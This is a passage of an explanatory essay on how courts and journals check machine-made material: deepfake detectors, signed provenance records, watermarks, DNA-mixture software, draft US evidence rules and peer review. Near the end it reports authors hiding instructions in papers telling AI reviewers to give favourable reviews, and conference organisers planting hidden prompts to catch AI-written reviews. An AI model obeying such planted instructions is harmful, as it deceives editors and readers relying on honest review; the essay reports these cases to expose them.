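All these figures also assume that forgers do not run the detector themselves. Suppose half of them do, and discard every version it flags. The detector then catches only 45 per cent of the fakes that reach a court, and if 2 per cent of recordings are fake, only about 16 per cent of its alarms are correct. If every forger screens fakes this way, the detector catches none and all its alarms are false. Keeping a detector secret would prevent this screening but also stop a defendant's expert from testing it.

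### Signed records of origin

A provenance record avoids some of these problems because it documents a file's history from the start. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. C2PA's signed metadata can record which camera captured an image, what software changed it and whether AI was involved, according to gen-ai.news' *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What’s Real* (2026).

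When a C2PA camera takes a photo, it records details such as the device and the time, computes a hash of the image and signs the package with a private key, a secret number that the manufacturer controls. Anyone can use software to check the signature against the matching public key and a certificate from a recognised authority that vouches for the key's owner. If somebody changes one pixel, the hash no longer matches the image. If somebody crops the photo in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a signed entry that refers to the earlier one.

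The signature comes from a device or a program, so it doesn't prove that the scene was real. A person who photographs a generated image on a good screen may get a correctly signed photo of a fake. Mounir Ibrahim of Truepic, a company that sells this technology, accepts that the technology is "not a silver bullet". In *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions* (2026), Ibrahim argues that authentication at capture verifies an image's origin, critical metadata and whether anyone has altered it. For a court, authentication at capture would replace several hours of an examiner's work with a check that either side could repeat.

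The record survives an exact copy of the file, but a screenshot loses it, and many messaging apps and social networks strip it out when they compress an upload. A missing record is therefore weak evidence of fakery. Suppose one genuine recording in 100 reaches court with its record intact and no fakes carry one. The record is then missing from 99 per cent of genuine recordings and all fakes, so its absence multiplies the odds of fakery by only 1.01. If 90 per cent of genuine recordings arrived with a record, its absence would multiply the odds by 10. Farid thinks the barrier to reaching this point is adoption, not technology, because people keep old phones for years. He wants police body cameras, dashboard cameras and CCTV to sign their footage, which could help courts sooner, since a few public bodies buy most police equipment.

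Until provenance records are common, they are better at confirming real footage than at exposing fakes. In an article on C2PA and the war in Ukraine, the Japanese journalist Nobuyoshi Kodera (2026) writes that people had hoped the standard would expose fakes, but now that generated video looks real, they increasingly use it to prove that footage is genuine.

The weak point is the camera's signing key, since anyone who obtains it can sign any image. The Russian company ElcomSoft broke Canon's earlier system for verifying photos in 2010 and Nikon's in 2011 by extracting the signing keys. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the C2PA certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer found that the camera would sign an image it had not taken. Nikon could respond quickly once the flaw was public, but a court would have had no reason to doubt a forged photo signed before then. Few people outside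 the manufacturer can examine how a camera stores its key.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden mark in the content itself, such as a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels of an image or the sound of a voice. Because the mark is not in the metadata, it can survive compression and often survives a screenshot. But a forger can weaken it by adding noise or passing the image through another generator, or avoid it by using an open model on a private computer.

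Text watermarks work by influencing a language model's choice of words. The model picks each next word, or part of a word, partly at random, and Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector* (2026) explains that a company can make some choices very slightly more likely. The article discusses the watermark that Anthropic introduced in response to the EU's AI Act, and says Google already appears to mark Gemini's text in a similar way. In a simple scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key divides the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured lists before each word, and the detector counts the favoured words.

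The mark is harder to detect in short texts. If the two lists are equal in size, a person writing 200 words without the key will use about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. A 200-word text with 130 favoured words is more than four standard deviations above that, which would happen by chance less than once in 50,000 texts. In a 20-word message, the same proportion would be 13 favoured words where 10 are expected, which is ordinary. The method works for a long statement but not for a threatening text message. A thorough rewrite also removes most of the mark.

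An AI watermark on a photo doesn't prove that the event it shows was faked. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine picture can ask an AI tool to sharpen it, and the result may carry the tool's watermark. An examiner who finds a watermark still has to determine what the AI changed.

Whoever holds the key decides who can check for the mark. If a company keeps its detector private, courts must ask the company to check. If it publishes the detector, as OpenAI has done with a verification tool, anyone can check an image, but a forger can also keep altering a fake until the tool no longer detects it.

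Farid has proposed that AI companies also keep a hash of every image they generate, along with when and for whom they made it. A court could then ask each company whether it had generated a disputed image. A match would be nearly conclusive evidence that it had. If the company found no match, the court could rule out only that company's systems, and only if the log were complete and the image had not changed too much to match. The court would be relying on the company's records about its own product, much as British courts once relied on Fujitsu.

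## Evidence rules for machine-made material

In American federal courts, the judge, not the examiner, decides whether a jury may see a disputed recording. The judge applies the Federal Rules of Evidence, which many states copy. Rule 901 covers authentication, such as when someone says a voice message is fake. Rule 702 covers the reliability of expert testimony, such as an analyst's account of what a program concluded from a DNA sample. Rule 901 is far easier to satisfy. The side offering an item needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find it genuine, and the jury then decides whether it is. Under Rule 702, the judge must first find it more likely than not that the method is sound and that the expert applied it properly.

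Better technology has opened gaps in Rules 901 and 702. A witness fooled by a forged video can authenticate it under Rule 901, and a program's conclusion may avoid Rule 702 if no expert presents it. The committee that drafts the rules has been working since 2023 on two additions, Rule 901(c) for suspected fakes and Rule 707 for computer conclusions. Both would change how often a court needs a specialist.

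### Two DNA programs and one murder case

Courts have dealt with one kind of computer-generated conclusion, the analysis of DNA mixtures, for more than a decade. A DNA profile lists which two versions of a repeated sequence a person carries at each of about twenty places on the chromosomes. An instrument shows each version as a peak, and a taller peak means more DNA. When several people have touched a gun, their peaks overlap, and the weakest may not appear.

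TrueAllele, from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, and STRmix, from forensic scientists in New Zealand and Australia, both interpret such mixtures. Each program tries out possible combinations of contributors, gives more weight to those that explain the peak heights well, and reports a likelihood ratio:

P(these peaks | the suspect contributed) ÷ P(these peaks | an unknown person contributed instead).

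A ratio of 1,000 means that the peaks are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed as if he did not. The odds that he contributed also depend on the other evidence, so they are not necessarily 1,000 to one. Confusing the two made the figure "one in 73 million" so damaging to Sally Clark.

Two sound programs can give very different ratios. Suppose a sample contains DNA from a victim, who has versions 12 and 14, and from one other person. The peaks show 12, 14 and 16, so the other person must be 12/16, 14/16 or 16/16. If each version makes up a tenth of those in the population, 2 per cent of people are 12/16, 2 per cent are 14/16 and 1 per cent are 16/16. The suspect is 14/16. One program, judging by the peak heights, gives a weight of 0.8 to 14/16, 0.15 to 12/16 and 0.05 to 16/16, and reports

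0.8 ÷ (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.01) ≈ 41.

Another program, which models peak heights differently, assigns 0.1 to 14/16, 0.8 to 12/16 and 0.1 to 16/16, and reports a ratio of about 5. Programs multiply their ratios across locations, so after three locations like this one the results would be roughly 69,000 for the first program and 150 for the second.

Neither program has made an arithmetical mistake, and a court cannot look up the true ratio, because the ratio depends on the model. But researchers can mix DNA from known people and count how often a program favours someone whose DNA is not there. In 2016 PCAST accepted that such tests supported the programs for mixtures of up to three people, if each person supplied at least a fifth of the DNA, but it wanted more tests by groups with no link to the developers. Laboratories have since tested larger mixtures, often with the developers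 as co-authors, but a draft NIST review in 2021 still found too little public data for outsiders to judge how reliable mixture analysis is.

The two programs, TrueAllele and STRmix, disagreed in a New York murder case. Someone strangled 12-year-old Garrett Phillips in Potsdam in 2011, and prosecutors later charged Oral Hillary, a former boyfriend of the boy's mother. Scrapings from under the boy's fingernails held a trace of someone else's DNA. Mark Perlin, who developed TrueAllele, found no statistical support for a link to Hillary, while an analysis with STRmix did. In 2016 the judge excluded the STRmix result because the state police laboratory had not run its own validation tests, and he acquitted Hillary after a trial without a jury. He did not have to decide which program was right, and it is hard to see how a jury could have decided that.

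### Reading the source code

In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey murder case, TrueAllele linked the defendant, Corey Pickett, to items police had recovered after a shooting in 2017. His lawyers asked for the program's source code. Cybergenetics offered an inspection under tight conditions, including a million dollars in liability if the code leaked. Perlin said the program had about 170,000 lines and that a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to get through it.

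In 2021 a New Jersey appeal court ordered the state to give the defence the code of a DNA-analysis program, under a court order protecting its secrecy, before a judge decided whether the jury could hear the program's result. The court noted that outsiders and users had found faults in similar programs. Errors in STRmix had affected 60 cases in Queensland, and a defence expert who read the code of New York City's own program had found an undisclosed step that dropped some of the data.

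Perlin argues that nobody needs the code to test a program, just as researchers measured fingerprint examiners' errors without looking at how they reason. But testing a program and reading its code catch different faults. Testing shows how often a program errs on samples like those tested, but it may miss a fault that appears only with an unusual sample, much as a Horizon bug could affect one branch on one night. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court allowed TrueAllele evidence although the defence had not seen the code. Perlin had testified at the trial, so the defence could at least question the person who knew the program best, though he also owned part of the company that sold it.

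Access to code helps a defendant only if they can find someone who understands both software and the statistics of DNA mixtures. The ruling in Pickett therefore created work for a very small group of people. It also gave the defence a way to check the program without relying on its developer.

### Computer conclusions without an expert

In all these cases a human expert presented the program's result, so the ordinary tests for expert testimony applied. The rules are much less clear when a police officer submits a printout without an expert. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the committee's chair, federal judge Jesse Furman (2026), gives the example of facial recognition evidence from a witness who "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. The opposing party cannot cross-examine the program, and the witness can tell them nothing useful about it.

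Draft Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's conditions to such evidence. The committee published a version for comment in August 2025 that covered all "machine-generated" evidence except the output of simple scientific instruments. It received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

The version that committee members preferred in May 2026 covers only artificial intelligence. It applies when a party offers AI output without an expert witness and the same conclusion from a human would have to satisfy Rule 702. The party must then meet Rule 702's conditions on data, method and application, and give the other side advance notice. The rule does not cover facts that a judge may accept without proof, such as a distance from Google Maps.

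The committee's draft note lists what a judge should examine. The data used to train the system should represent the people in the case, so a face-matching program trained mostly on white men would be suspect if the defendant were a black woman. Someone, preferably independent of the developer, should have tested the system in similar conditions. The opposing party should have enough information to understand how it works. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude it, unless an expert can show how the developers trained it and that tests found a low error rate. This exception matters because few people can fully explain any large AI model.

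The agenda book for the May meeting of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) contains three redrafts, which differ mainly in when a party has to produce a human expert.

| Version | Expert at the judge's hearing | Expert at trial |
|---|---|---|
| Present rules | Only if the party chooses | Only if the party chooses |
| Published draft, 2025 | Not required, though hard to do without | Not required |
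| Redraft 1 | Always | Not required |
| Redraft 2, which members preferred | Ordinarily | Not required |
| Redraft 3 | Always | Always |

Redraft 2 would let a judge accept other proof, such as convincing tests by neutral researchers, "in exceptional circumstances". It would therefore create the least extra work for experts, and might create even less as testing improved. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objects that the tests will usually come from the manufacturer, which has a strong incentive to overstate accuracy. It adds that a generally accurate device can fail in one case because someone calibrated it badly or forgot to update the software. A witness who examined the machine might detect such a fault, but test results cannot show it.

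Redraft 1 would require expert evidence every time, but only at a hearing before the judge. That evidence can be a written statement, so one well-informed specialist could serve many cases.

Redraft 3 would admit AI output only if a qualified expert on the process that produced it is available for cross-examination at trial. Of all the versions, it would increase demand for specialists the most. Defendants would gain someone to question, but the people who best understand how a commercial product works usually work for the company that sells it, as did Gareth Jenkins, the Fujitsu engineer who vouched for Horizon. A defendant who wanted an independent view would still have to pay for one.

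Daniel Capra, who drafts the committee's rules, points out that a rule can require an expert to appear but can't easily specify what the expert must say. An expert who testified only to pushing a button might technically satisfy it. He also notes that no federal evidence rule has ever required a party to call an expert at trial. Redraft 3 would in effect turn Rule 707 into Rule 702. Capra, who compares Rule 707 to a road sign that says "Go Back," does not mind this, since he hopes parties will never use the rule and will call a proper expert instead.

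### The Justice Department and the defenders

The Justice Department opposes any Rule 707. It mainly argues that if a court would require an expert to present the output, Rule 702 already applies, and if it would not, Rule 707 by its own terms would not apply. This assumes that judges recognise expert conclusions. If a judge lets an officer read out a program's conclusion because it looks like a routine printout, the judge will not apply Rule 702, although it would have applied to a human who reached the same conclusion.

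The department is more persuasive about scope. Its letter lists security cameras, door-badge logs, hospital monitors and accounting software, and courts routinely accept evidence from all of these without hearing how they work. In a medical negligence case, for example, doctors can interpret a fetal heart monitor's readings but could not explain its circuits, and the manufacturer is usually not involved in the lawsuit. Requiring a specialist for every such device would occupy scarce experts with machines that nobody doubts. To address this, the redrafts replace "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence". But they define AI as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set, and a lawyer could argue that this covers the software that steadies a phone's video.

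The department also expects problems with timing. Courts often set the deadline for naming experts months before the deadline for challenging them. A party that relied on a program without naming an expert could face a challenge when it was too late to find one, so cautious parties would hire experts just in case. All three redrafts would require the party to notify the opponent of the evidence, but none would require the opponent to object early. A single ruling against a program could also hurt the government in later cases, since it would encourage every later defendant to cite it.

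The letter's claim that independent validation of forensic software is "meaningless" is a much weaker objection. Its reason is that each laboratory must test a program with its own staff and instruments. The New York judge who excluded STRmix agreed that a laboratory's own tests matter. But a laboratory that tests only its own use of a program may not discover a flaw in the program itself, and all its witnesses work for the organisation whose results are in dispute.

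Public defenders mostly support the rule. Nicole Owens, who directs the federal defenders' office in Idaho, told the committee that prosecutors already introduce machine-generated conclusions through police officers and case agents who cannot explain them. She distinguishes a tool that copies a phone's contents, which may need no expert, from an AI tool that infers the key contacts from the copied messages. She says trial judges often rule on these questions without writing an opinion, so a search of published cases will not find those rulings.

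The two sides therefore disagree about a fact that nobody has measured. A witness in a packet of hearing testimony from U.S. Courts (2026) searched the case law in January and found no attempt to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert. But Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that civil and criminal litigators have warned that judges already accept AI evidence at face value. Owens's point explains why the search would find nothing even if she were right, but it does not show that she is. Both sides also have a stake, because prosecutors offer much of this evidence and defenders have to answer it.

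Opinion outside the government does not divide neatly between prosecution and defence. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony, according to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*. The American Bar Association opposes it as redundant, LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, also wants to keep unreliable AI evidence from juries, but its *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argues that the published wording would let in more unreliable testimony. Several other commenters worried that the wording gave parties a way to get AI output admitted without an expert. Redrafts 1 and 3 would largely meet this objection, and redraft 2 would meet it in part.

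When an expert does testify, judges have dealt with machine-made evidence without a special rule. In *Jackson v. NuVasive*, a Delaware patent case, the judge excluded a damages expert's use of a commercial score of patent importance because the expert could not explain how the tool calculated it. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York trust dispute, an expert had checked his calculations with Microsoft's Copilot but could not remember what he had typed. The court entered the same question several times and got a different figure each time. The court needed no specialist to see this problem, but its test would not have caught a program that gave the same wrong figure every time.

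### The draft rule on deepfakes

Rule 901's low standard made sense when forging a video took skill, time and money. In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a federal case in Virginia, one party said a recording of a telephone call was a deepfake. The judge held a hearing and accepted the recording because a person who knew the speaker's voice had identified it.

Draft Rule 901(c) would have required more. It has two steps:

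1. A party who says that generative AI fabricated an item must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did. Saying that deepfakes are easy to make would not be enough.
2. If the challenger does this, the party offering the item must convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

The burden moves to the side offering the recording, and the judge makes a decision that would normally go to the jury. If a judge thinks, after hearing everything, that a recording is as likely to be fake as genuine, the jury would hear the recording under the present rule but not under the draft. If the judge admits the recording, the challenger may still tell the jury that it is fake.

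The committee expects that a witness with knowledge would usually no longer be enough at the second step, since the witness may sincerely believe a fake is genuine. By Goldman's arithmetic, a witness who recognises a voice adds nothing if a good clone would convince her as often as the real voice would. But a witness who was in the room and heard the threat can testify about the event itself, and the recording may then matter much less.

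Elizabeth Shapiro, representing the Justice Department, asked how anyone could take the first step if AI fakes are undetectable. Capra answered that a challenger might point to the device a file came from, or to its place among other files. Furman had the opposite worry, that a defendant might only have to swear he was not the person in the video. Capra thought the judge would have to decide whether such a statement was enough. The committee has not settled that question, though the answer largely determines who must hire an examiner. If a sworn denial is enough, anyone with a genuine recording may need a specialist whenever an opponent is willing to lie under oath. If it isn't, an honest person who has been impersonated must find a specialist first, possibly without access to the phone that holds the original.

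A detector's alarm should not automatically be enough either. If 2 per cent of recordings are fake, an alarm from the detector in the earlier example means there is only a 27 per cent chance that the recording is fake. A finding of fabrication means that fabrication is more likely than not, so the alarm alone should fail the first step. A judge who knew only that the detector catches 90 per cent of fakes would probably accept the alarm as enough for that step.

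The draft also covers only generative AI. Capra defends this limit by arguing that other forgeries are easier to expose and that a wider rule would disturb settled law, for example on social media posts. But the mother in the British custody case used ordinary editing software on a real call, and even the man she impersonated could not hear anything wrong with it. Either the rule would not have applied to her recording, or the parents would first have had to argue about which software she used. Judge James Dever, who chairs the committee that supervises all the federal rules, asked why the new standard should not apply to every alleged forgery, and Furman suggested that this would remove the need to define generative AI.

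### Courts with and without specialists

Meanwhile, judges have been deciding these disputes under the old rules. In *State v. Amyda* (2026), an Iowa appeal court upheld the use of a video that showed a man committing sexual abuse. Police never found the recording device, but the victim recognised her bedroom and the man's tattoo. Amyda said throughout the trial that the video might be a deepfake but offered no evidence, and the court called his theory speculative. The court needed no specialist, and the result would have been the same under Rule 901(c). However, the judges treated the possibility of a deepfake as something the jury could weigh, which let Amyda keep suggesting it without support.

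New York's highest court took almost the opposite view a few weeks later. In *Matter of M.S.*, a family court case about videos that appeared to show an adult having sex with a child, the court held by four votes to three that nobody had properly authenticated the videos. The furniture in them matched the real room, but the majority gave this little weight because most forgers start from real pictures of places. It also noted that someone with technical skill had possessed the videos. Judge Singas, dissenting, objected that the decision seemed to require a video expert whenever a party says "deepfake", and called draft Rule 901(c) a better approach.

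The majority was right that a matching room is weaker evidence than it used to be, because a forger with one photograph of a bedroom can put anyone in it. But to fabricate a video of a crime, a forger still needs a motive, a source of pictures and an opportunity, and a court can ask about those without an examiner. Requiring expert proof in every case would also be hardest on people who can't pay for it, and in a child abuse case, wrongly excluding a real video may harm the child.

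When only one side can afford an expert, the evidence may be very one-sided. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man suing over a fight with casino security guards in Las Vegas said that someone had inserted words he never spoke into the footage, and pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the video. The police supplied a statement from their systems administrator, and the casino's owner a report from a forensic analyst, both vouching for the files. The judge watched the footage, saw no sign of alteration and rejected the claim. He was probably right, but the plaintiff had no expert of his own, and both statements came from the organisations he accused. In *United States v. Martinez* (2026), a Californian defendant who said that the government's wiretap recordings were fabricated asked to inspect the equipment that had captured them. The judge refused and said he could put his argument to the jury,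 though without the equipment he would have had little to show them.

Some fakes are bad enough for a judge to catch unaided. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California housing dispute, the plaintiffs submitted a video of a supposed witness. Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared it with a genuine video of the same woman and noticed a flat voice, odd pauses and a mouth that did not match the words. The file's metadata also listed an iPhone 6, but the plaintiffs' account required a much later model. She dismissed the case as a punishment. She also suspected other exhibits, but wrote that the court lacked "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them. Capra called the video one of the worst deepfakes ever, so the case is weak evidence that judges would catch a good one.

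### What a survey of judges can count

The Federal Judicial Center asked all federal trial judges about deepfakes before the May 2026 meeting. Of the 931 who replied, 15 (1.6 per cent) had dealt with a deepfake challenge. Of the judges who had not, 82 per cent said they would want some initial evidence before considering such a claim, as draft Rule 901(c) would require, and a narrow majority wanted the rules changed.

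The figure of 15 omits forgeries that nobody challenged and includes challenges to genuine recordings. It also leaves out state courts, which handle most family disputes and most crime. More than 1,100 judges, or 55 per cent, did not reply. Judges with relevant experience may have been more likely to reply, which would make the true share even lower.

Fabricated evidence can do harm without being challenged. In one case in the survey, a defendant pleaded guilty to obstructing justice after fabricating audio and video evidence that led to someone else's indictment. The question of deepfakes came up only at sentencing, and no judge ruled on it. It is not established that AI made the recordings, and a conventional forgery could have had the same effect. The indictment came before any judge had to apply Rule 901. Neither the present rule nor the draft would have stopped the recordings, because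 the rules on admitting evidence at trial do not bind a grand jury, the panel that approves federal indictments.

Judge Erica Yew of California told NBC News that she thinks fake evidence is much more common than public reports suggest, and that she knows of no central place where courts can record it. This is only her impression. A register of suspected fakes, including those discovered after a verdict, would give the committee better evidence than another survey of challenges.

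### Waiting or acting

Several committee members would rather wait. Offering fake evidence is a crime, which deters people, and judges have handled forged signatures for generations, with handwriting experts when needed. A new rule might also invite claims that nobody would otherwise make, and Shapiro predicted that the government would have to retain experts routinely. Detection and generation are changing so fast that a rule written now could be out of date by the time it took effect.

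The law professor Ed Cheng goes further and argues that no special rule will be needed even if fakes become common, because jurors will learn to trust a video no more than the person who presents it, as they did with other evidence that is easy to fake. Capra replies that many people could lose cases to fakes before jurors adjust, and that lowering everyone's trust would also hurt those with real recordings. Cheng's solution would reduce the need for specialists, but it would hurt people whose only good evidence is a recording, such as a tenant who filmed an assault when no one else was present.

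The strongest reason for acting is that rulemaking is slow. If the committee had published Rule 901(c) in the summer of 2026, the rule could not have taken effect before December 2028. Capra wanted to publish it and withdraw it later if the problem did not appear. He also argued that the fifteen judges and the New York decision showed that courts had already begun to need guidance.

The half of Rule 901(c) requiring a challenger to offer some evidence is less urgent, because most judges say they would already ask for it, and the Iowa court did so without difficulty. Judges cannot easily raise the standard for the party offering the recording on their own authority, because Rule 901 sets it. But the half of the rule that would raise it matters only when a challenger has made a credible case, as in *Burnley*, and so far there are very few such cases. For Rule 707, it would be useful to know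 how often AI conclusions reach juries through witnesses who cannot explain them. The Federal Judicial Center could ask judges about this, as it did about deepfakes.

The committee also has to consider the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. Its draft note would leave this to judges' existing powers, which let them stop a lawyer from suggesting without evidence that a video is false. In one federal case in New York, a judge overturned a verdict after the defence lawyer told jurors, with no basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

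In May 2026 the committee decided not to publish either draft and to hear from technical experts and trial lawyers first. Its next meeting is on 15 October, according to PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026). Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a group that represents corporate defendants, proposed in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* that the meeting consider whether a jury can properly test AI evidence at trial if no expert is there to cross-examine, which is the issue that separates redraft 2 from redraft 3.

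The two drafts were still drafts in November 2026, and Rules 901 and 702 continued to govern both kinds of dispute. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid worries about the burden on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had calculated in May that Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect in any form. If the committee published both drafts in the summer of 2027, the earliest effective date would be December 2029.

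## Checking scientific and mathematical claims

Under Daubert, American judges are supposed to consider whether other scientists have reviewed a method, so courts rely partly on checks that journals have already made. In peer review, an editor sends a manuscript to a few researchers in the same field, usually two to four, who read it without pay and advise whether to publish it. Mathematicians, unlike laboratory scientists, also have a much stronger check, the formal proof that a computer can verify.

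### What referees check and what they leave out

A referee asks whether the question is worth answering, whether the method suits it, whether the conclusions follow from the reported results, and whether the paper credits earlier work fairly. Few referees see the raw data, run the code, or go through a long proof line by line. In *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, Zong and Zhang (2026) rank the possible checks by depth, and ordinary peer review covers only the shallower ones.

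| Depth of check | What the checker does | Usual in peer review? |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Works out what the paper claims and assumes | Yes |
| Claim check | Examines one step, figure or citation | Some of them |
| Technical audit | Goes through most of a proof or method | Sometimes |
| Execution | Runs the supplied code or inspects the data | Rarely |
| Reproduction | Recreates the results with the same data and procedure | Rarely |
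| Replication | Tests the finding with new evidence | Almost never |

Referees miss many errors even in what they do read. In a study published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues put nine major errors into each of three short medical papers and sent them to about 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. The reviewers found about three of the nine errors per paper on average.

Raw data can change the verdict on a trial. John Carlisle, an English anaesthetist who screens clinical trials for the journal *Anaesthesia*, looked at 526 trials submitted between 2017 and 2020. He found false data in 2 per cent of trials when he had only the manuscript, and in 44 per cent when he had the spreadsheet with each patient's results. The gap exaggerates the problem, since at first he asked for spreadsheets only when a trial looked suspicious, and later from countries where he had found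 more trouble. But he could not have confirmed most of those suspicions from the manuscripts.

In April 2026 the journal *Technology, Mind, and Behavior* published a survey of 1,923 adults about AI and people's confidence in their work. Sandra Grinschgl, a researcher at the University of Bern, noticed that the bars in one chart did not match the numbers printed on them. She enlisted two colleagues, and the journal eventually retracted the paper because its only author refused to show the editors the data. Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks withdrawn papers, reported the case in *‘Give this paper a good review’*. The referees could have seen the faulty chart, but they would have needed the data to check for more serious problems.

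### More papers than reviewers can read

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, received 9,467 main-track submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to Zong and Zhang. More than 20,000 people reviewed the 2025 papers. At four reviews per paper, they would have written about 86,000 reviews, or more than four each. A conference can find nearly one reviewer per paper only by drawing heavily on its own authors, including many doctoral students, so reviewers' average experience can fall even if their number keeps up with submissions.

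Reviewing was already unreliable before the latest growth in submissions. In 2021 the NeurIPS organisers gave 882 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed about 23 per cent of them. Because the conference accepts only about a quarter of submissions, each committee rejected roughly half of the papers the other accepted. Some of this disagreement was about importance, on which experts can reasonably differ.

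The number of papers is now growing quickly in other fields too. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) reports that total submissions to arXiv, where mathematicians and physicists post work before review, rose by 26.8 per cent between the first eight months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. Entries in the mathematics list rose by 33.5 per cent, from 35,307 to 47,127. The number of authors with ten or more mathematics papers in those months rose by 170 per cent, though they still made up fewer than one author in 200.

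To estimate how much of the increase was specific to mathematics, Nee and colleagues built a weighted average of 18 other fields that had tracked mathematics closely from 2018 to 2025. It predicted 42,113 entries for 2026, and the actual number was 11.9 per cent higher. No other field differed as much from its own prediction, but with only 15 fields in that comparison, mathematics would rank first by chance one time in 15. The 11.9 per cent also doesn't measure AI's total effect, because researchers in the comparison fields use AI too.

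*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one system that generated complete machine-learning papers for about $15 each, and another that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. Kong and colleagues report that, as of June 2026, such systems had not consistently met the standards of major conferences, so someone still has to read each paper to judge whether it does. If four reviewers each spent four hours on every one of those 100 papers, they would need 1,600 hours in total.

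Nobody has a reliable count of how many papers and reviews AI now writes. In November 2025, Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, analysed papers and reviews from ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference. It classed 21 per cent of about 76,000 reviews as fully AI-generated, but only 1 per cent of the papers. In another 9 per cent of papers, more than half the text appeared to come from AI. The company has an interest in high numbers, but ordinary false alarms would not explain the figure for reviews. If the software wrongly flagged one human review in 100, that would account for about one of the 21 percentage points.

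In early 2026 the organisers of a third conference, ICML, hid instructions in the papers that would make a language model put particular phrases into its review. They found that about 1 per cent of all reviews came from people who had agreed not to use AI but had used it anyway, and they rejected about 500 papers by those reviewers. This method caught only reviewers who gave the file to a model and pasted in the answer without reading it closely, so the true share must be higher. Authors have also hidden instructions in papers to get favourable reviews. Retraction Watch reports that a biomechanics journal retracted a paper after Nick Brown, who investigates suspect research, found a hidden instruction in a figure telling any AI reviewer to give a good review.

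Invented references are easier to count. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and reported that one in 277 of those published in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that did not exist, up from one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023. Anyone can check a reference in minutes, as with Hancock's declaration, but thousands of papers with invented references were still published. The editors of one education journal published an editorial in which at least nine of the 31 references were wrong or invented.

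### The volunteers who look for fraud

Journals leave much of the search for deliberate fraud to outsiders. The Dutch microbiologist Elisabeth Bik and two colleagues examined the images in 20,621 peer-reviewed biomedical papers from 40 journals, and reported in 2016 that 3.8 per cent contained problematic figures, at least half of which looked deliberately manipulated. Bik did the initial screening by eye, looking for the same photograph of cells or protein bands presented as different experiments, sometimes after being rotated, stretched or cropped.

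The psychologists Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons do similar work on data through their blog, Data Colada. In one case they opened a hidden part of an Excel file that records the order in which the program calculates cells. Some rows were out of sequence, and the record suggested that someone had moved them from one experimental group to the other. The study was by Francesca Gino, a Harvard professor, who denies falsifying data. She sued the three bloggers and Harvard for $25 million in 2023. A judge dismissed the defamation claims in 2024, and Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025.

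Few people have both the skill for this work and the nerve to publish what they find. Sholto David, a biologist in Wales, posted a list of suspect images in papers from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in January 2024, and the institute soon began to retract six papers and correct 31. Reporters also do some of this work. Retraction Watch exposed a network that mass-produced medical papers, some of which major journals had accepted, and a preprint site then withdrew three of the network's manuscripts. Retraction Watch also reported in August 2026 that a biology journal had pulled more than 100 articles over manipulated peer review.

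Corrections usually come after people have used the result. A May 2025 paper claiming that ChatGPT greatly improves students' learning was cited hundreds of times before its publisher retracted it, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. The investigators' best methods also depend on fraudsters being careless. Bik's method finds reused pictures, but a fraudster with an image generator can make a new picture for every experiment and leave no duplicates.

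Zong and Zhang want to direct this scarce effort better. They propose a shared record of who has checked which claim and how deeply, with a score for deciding what to check next:

priority ∝ (fit × uncertainty × value × neglect × independence × gain) ÷ cost.

Fit is how well the checker's skills suit the task, neglect is how little attention the claim has had, and gain is what a check of that depth would add. Because the factors multiply, a check by someone from the author's own laboratory scores close to zero however skilled the person is. Checkers would also record a judgment before seeing anyone else's, much as in blind verification of fingerprints. The scheme would spread experts' attention more sensibly but would not increase the number of experts. Someone would also have to estimate a claim's uncertainty and value for the score to be meaningful.

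### Twelve referees and the Kepler conjecture

Mathematicians ran into the limits of refereeing long before AI. In 1611 Johannes Kepler guessed that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74 per cent, of the space. In 1998 the American mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof. He had reduced the infinitely many possible arrangements to about 5,000 kinds of local cluster, then used a computer to solve about 100,000 optimisation problems to show that none could beat the pyramid. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of argument and three gigabytes of programs and data.

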